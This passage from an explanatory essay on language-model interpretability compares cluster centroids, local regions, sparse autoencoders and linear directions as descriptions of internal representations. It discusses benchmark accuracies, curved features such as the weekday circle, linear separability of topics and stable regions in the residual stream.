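Squared error counts every part of a vector equally, whether or not later layers use it. Shafran and colleagues therefore also used MIB, a public benchmark that tests whether a method can locate a particular variable inside a model. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies the components that supposedly hold the variable from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes as expected.

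Three of the variables are attributes of an entity such as a city: its continent, language and country. The fourth is a pointer in multiple-choice questions, which records the position of the correct answer. For regions, a learned mask selected which components to copy. In a further test on Gemma, the mask could use only the centroids. These are the accuracies in Gemma, in per cent:

| Variable | SAE | PCA | Regions | Centroids only | DAS |
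|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 72 | 70 | 86 | 86 | 84 |
| Language | 59 | 56 | 64 | 64 | 70 |
| Country | 56 | 53 | 60 | 59 | 68 |
| Answer position | 65 | 78 | 80 | 39 | 92 |

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the vectors vary most. DAS uses labelled examples to search for the linear subspace that encodes the variable.

Without the local coordinates, accuracy on the attributes changed by at most a point, but accuracy on the pointer fell by half, to 39%. The results for individual layers suggest that the centroids lost nearly all of the pointer. With local coordinates included, the regions scored between 36% and 47% in each of Gemma's first 17 layers and 80% in the next. The centroids therefore did about as well as the full regions do in layers where the pointer does not yet seem to be available.

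The result for country is weaker than it looks. In Gemma's last layers, the SAE and a mask over the raw coordinates both scored close to 50% on that task, so a method may score about 50% even when it finds little of use. If so, the regions beat that baseline by ten points and the centroids by nine, and neither found the variable very well.

The mixtures in this test were also much smaller than those described above. Shafran and colleagues trained new ones on the benchmark's own prompts, with 25 or 50 regions for the attributes and 100 or 250 for the pointer. The test therefore doesn't show whether a general list of 32,000 centroids would preserve information about which country a city is in when the city appears in ordinary text.

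### Why an attribute can survive when a pointer can't

Paris is in France in every prompt that mentions it. If the vectors for Paris mostly fall in one region, averaging them removes the effects of the surrounding text but keeps the information about the country. Attributes like this also take few values, and cities on the same continent probably have similar vectors for other reasons, such as similar histories and names. A few dozen centroids can therefore be enough to capture such an attribute.

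A pointer has no such fixed link to the content. Suppose a question asks what colour a banana is, and "yellow" is the second option. Swapping the first two options changes the pointer from the second option to the first, but leaves the question, the words and the correct answer the same. The two prompts probably have similar vectors and share a region.

Suppose each question's vector is the sum of a topic part of length 10 and a pointer part of length 2. There are four possible pointer parts, one for each answer position, and all topic and pointer parts are at right angles to each other. If the four positions are equally common, each topic's centroid contains the average of the four pointer parts, so it doesn't distinguish between positions. The pointer adds only 3 to the squared distance between a vector and its topic's centroid, whereas merging two equally common topics would add 50. A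 clustering algorithm with few centroids will therefore separate the topics first. Separating the positions as well would take four centroids per topic. A description using regions would need only three local coordinates per topic, because four points span only three dimensions.

Topic is the only other thing that varies in the example. Real prompts vary in many other ways, which the same centroids also have to represent, and this may be why 250 were not enough.

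### The case for directions

The test counts against clusters, but it doesn't show that regions are necessary. When Shafran and colleagues used a single region for all the prompts, with as many directions as each region in the mixture had, it matched the full mixture on the three attributes. A city's continent can be read either from the region its vector falls in or from its coordinates along directions that apply to every city.

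On the pointer task, the single region reached only 35% in both Gemma and Llama. PCA, which also uses one set of directions for all prompts, reached 78% in Gemma and 74% in Llama, where the regions reached only 70.5%. DAS reached 92% in both models with a single linear subspace. The pointer therefore seems to lie along directions that work for every prompt, although Shafran and colleagues take the single region's result as evidence that complex variables need local directions. The single region may have failed because its 25 or 50 directions captured larger sources of variation instead.

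Shared directions have a further advantage over regions, because a mixture learns separate local directions for each region even when the same change occurs in all of them. For example, Gupta and colleagues found that different contexts move the vectors for all seven weekdays by roughly the same amount in the same direction. A mixture with one region per day would have to learn that movement seven times, while a sum of a day and a context needs to represent it only once.

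### Are sparse autoencoders harder to interpret?

Shafran and colleagues argue that regions are much easier to interpret than the directions of an SAE. They took 50 vectors for each method and split each vector into the parts that the method adds together. With regions there are two parts, the centroid $\mu_k$ and the local offset $W_k z$. With an SAE there is one part for every active direction. They then computed how much of the total length came from interpretable parts:

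$$\text{IF}(x) = \frac{\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{interpretable}} \lVert v_i \rVert}{\sum_i \lVert v_i \rVert}$$

The average was 0.96 for regions and 0.29 for SAEs. About 75% of the active SAE directions had no clear connection to the text.

The comparison may be unfair to SAEs because the two methods were tested differently. A language model judged each SAE direction separately, by comparing the text with a description from Neuronpedia, a public database of automatically generated labels. Human annotators judged all ten coordinates of a region's local offset together. They checked whether the vectors nearest to x within the region shared a concept that the farthest ones lacked. SAE directions might also do better if annotators judged them as a group.

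The measure also doesn't count what a method fails to reconstruct. A single k-means centroid with a recognisable theme would score a perfect 1, although it loses more than either alternative. Because the measure weights parts by length, a centroid also scores higher for containing the offset that all tokens share, even though that offset doesn't help to distinguish one text from another.

Similar objections apply to the benchmark. Regions beat SAEs on all four variables in both models, but the mixtures had been trained on the benchmark's own prompts and the SAEs on general text.

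The steering experiments are a fairer comparison, because they used the large mixtures trained on the Pile. Starting from the prompt "I think that", Shafran and colleagues moved the last token's vector part of the way to a centroid:

$$x \leftarrow (1 - \alpha)\,x + \alpha\,\mu_k$$

Steering with SAEs instead added a multiple of one direction. GPT-4o-mini rated the continuations for fluency and for how well they matched the intended concept. The median score for centroids was about twice that for SAEs in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, although centroids did worse in Llama's layer 8. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than either method.

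So moving a vector toward a centroid is a good way to change the subject, but that doesn't mean the centroid is a good substitute for the vector. At α = 0.5, half of the original vector remains to keep the sentence coherent, whereas full replacement (α = 1) leaves none of it.

### Circles and curves

A direction may also be the wrong unit for some concepts. Engels and colleagues give a definition for when a feature with several dimensions is more than a collection of simpler ones. They call it reducible if, after some rotation and shift, it splits into parts a and b that meet either of these conditions:

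- The parts are statistically independent, so that $p(a, b) = p(a)\,p(b)$. Latitude and longitude are roughly like this.
- The parts never occur together, as with a separate direction for each breed of dog.

A circle meets neither condition. On a circle of radius 1, the coordinates satisfy $a^2 + b^2 = 1$, so knowing one leaves at most two options for the other. Both coordinates are nonzero almost everywhere, and rotating the circle changes neither fact. Engels and colleagues searched for such features by grouping SAE directions with high cosine similarity. Besides the circle of weekdays, they found one for months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and one for the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2.

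In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) model a vector as a sum of points on a few curved surfaces from a large collection. One point might represent the weekday and another the temperature. A sum of ordinary directions is the special case in which every surface is a straight ray.

An SAE could represent such a surface with a small, fixed set of directions that together span the space around it, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture. It could also use a different direction for each part of the surface, such as one active for Monday and another for Tuesday, which they call tiling. Dilution is a messier form of tiling in which many redundant directions are active for overlapping parts.

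Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of five designs were trained on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B to test how many of their directions it took to reconstruct each surface. Reconstruction kept improving as directions were added well beyond the number of dimensions the surface occupied, which indicates dilution, meaning that the SAEs spread the surface over more directions than it has dimensions. On the surface for calendar years, some directions tracked the last digit and so were active for one year in every ten, while others tracked the decade.

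This helps defend SAEs, because a direction that covers one short stretch of a curve may look meaningless in isolation, which would lower SAEs' score in Shafran and colleagues' comparison. Steering along it would push the vector off the curve. But researchers would then have to find out which directions belong together, and cosine similarity did not recover the groups in Bhalla and colleagues' test. Grouping directions that were active together worked better, though Bhalla and colleagues regard this as only a workaround.

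Tiling also makes an SAE more like a list of clusters. Seven weekday directions that are never active together act as seven cluster labels, each with a strength. Unlike a single cluster label, the SAE can still add directions to represent the rest of the text.

Bhalla and colleagues also moved vectors from one weekday's centroid towards the next and saw the model's predictions change smoothly. They take this as evidence that the model uses the curve. Gupta and colleagues found that the result depends on the layer. When they moved around the circle at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, close to the output, the predictions changed smoothly, but at layer 2 they stayed almost constant near each day and changed quickly in between. A smooth change near the output is therefore weak evidence that positions between the days mean anything.

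Seven centroids, one for each day, would keep the day but lose both the time of day and how certain the sentence is. Gupta and colleagues used sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" and recorded the vector at the full stop. Uncertainty between the days moved the vector towards the middle of the circle rather than along the arc between them. At an even split, the vector was 21% to 27% closer to the centre than when the sentence was certain. A region for each day, with a local direction pointing towards the centre, would keep both the day and the certainty.

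*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) suggests that a position between extremes can be meaningful. The study searched Gemma 2 9B for groups of SAE directions whose combined output forms a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. A position inside the shape might represent uncertainty between the corners. In one candidate, the corners seemed to correspond to first-, second- and third-person text. For 5 of 13 candidates, the position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single direction did on at least one of two sets of examples. This was true for none of three random groups. Levinson calls this preliminary evidence.

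Line lengths are the clearest case for describing a representation as a curve, because the model computes with positions along it. Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds up token lengths to get its position on a curve of character counts. Attention heads then "twist" the curves to estimate how much room is left on the line. The same twist can cover every line width, whereas a list of clusters would need a separate entry for each combination of count and width, or thousands of entries for widths up to 80 characters.

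The curve and the list are partly compatible even here, because families of sparse features divide the curve into overlapping stretches. Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to place cells, neurons that are active when an animal is in a particular location. Unlike clusters, these features overlap, so when two neighbouring features are partly active, their relative strengths give a position between them.

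### Topics that a flat boundary can separate

Some evidence looks more favourable to clusters. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) studies 11 decoder-only models, from GPT-2 to a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. It uses abstracts of scientific papers from six fields, including physics, mathematics and computer science, with up to 20,000 abstracts per field. For every pair of fields, it tests whether a flat boundary, or hyperplane, can separate the vectors of each abstract's last token by field.

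In the deeper layers, most of the 15 pairs of subjects were perfectly separable. The usual exception was computer science and electrical engineering. Saglam and colleagues then masked words, starting with the rarest, to see whether technical terms explained the result. Computer science and electrical engineering were no longer separable at a masking threshold of 10%, but accuracy for other pairs stayed high up to a threshold of 50% to 60%.

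The result isn't an artefact of having too few texts. In d dimensions, a hyperplane can usually separate even randomly labelled points if there are fewer than about 2d of them, which is roughly 10,000 for the widest model. A pair of full-sized fields has 40,000 texts. The last token is also unlikely to be the cause, because most abstracts presumably end in a full stop.

Saglam and colleagues call the groups clusters, but groups can be separable without a gap between them, as when a boundary divides an evenly filled line of points. Their result shows that the vectors predict the field, but a vector's position along the direction at right angles to the boundary would predict it just as well. The result doesn't show that the fields form separate groups, or that the average physics vector could replace the vector for a particular physics abstract.

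They also compared the same questions with and without an added instruction of about 15 tokens to reason step by step. These two sets of vectors were separable even more often than the fields were. The same space can contain boundaries both between fields and between prompts with and without the instruction, which suits a description by directions better than one by clusters.

### Regions where the output barely changes

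The best evidence that a model itself treats nearby vectors alike comes from *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. At each step on the line from one prompt's last-token vector, A, to another's, B, both taken after the first layer, the study measured how far the final vector had moved:

$$d(\alpha) = \lVert F(A) - F(A + \alpha(B - A)) \rVert$$

Here F stands for the rest of the model, and α runs from 0 to 1 in 50 steps.

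Between "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" replacing "very", the output hardly changed at first, jumped sharply and then levelled off. The most likely next word is "quiet" for the first prompt and "a" for the second. The study interprets the flat stretches as two stable regions with a boundary between them. Dissimilar prompts typically had only one such jump between them, even though hundreds or thousands of MLP units switched on or off along the way.

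The same pattern appeared across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts in Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Randomly initialised models showed almost straight lines instead, and the jumps became sharper with training and model size. Models therefore learn stable regions, whereas attention can merge tokens even with random weights.

If the output is constant throughout a region, replacing any vector in it with another loses little. The replacement claim needs this property, which bare centroids lacked in the pointer test. The two results may not conflict, because they concern different depths in the model. The stable regions were measured mainly after the first layer, and the jumps were smoother in a check after the seventh. The pointer appears in Gemma only after 17 layers. Gemma was also a notable exception to the pattern in the stable-region study, so the centroid-only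 test may have used a model family in which centroids do unusually badly.

It is less clear that prompts with similar meanings share a stable region. For "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curve was nearly straight, which the study takes as a sign that both vectors lie in the same region. But random models also produce straight curves, which the study takes as a sign that they have no regions. The curves show change relative to the total distance between the two outputs, so a straight curve is evidence of a shared region only if that distance is small. In larger Qwen2 models, the curves for similar and dissimilar pairs looked more alike, and the study suggests that better models may make more precise predictions even for very similar prompts.

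A stable region can also be long and narrow rather than a compact ball around a centroid. Gupta and colleagues measured how strongly small changes at layer 2 affected layer 28, at many points on and around the weekday circle. The effect was smallest at the seven days, but these areas of low sensitivity extended inwards and outwards like the spokes of a wheel. The pattern weakened but did not vanish when they excluded the model's scores for the weekday names, so those scores accounted for only part of it. Such a region is easier to describe with a centroid and a local direction than with a centroid alone.

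No one yet knows how many stable regions a model has, and the study of stable regions offers only indirect evidence of their size. If unrelated prompts nearly always fall in different regions, as the 1,000 pairs suggest, there could be very many regions, and each might cover little more than one prompt and its closest variants.
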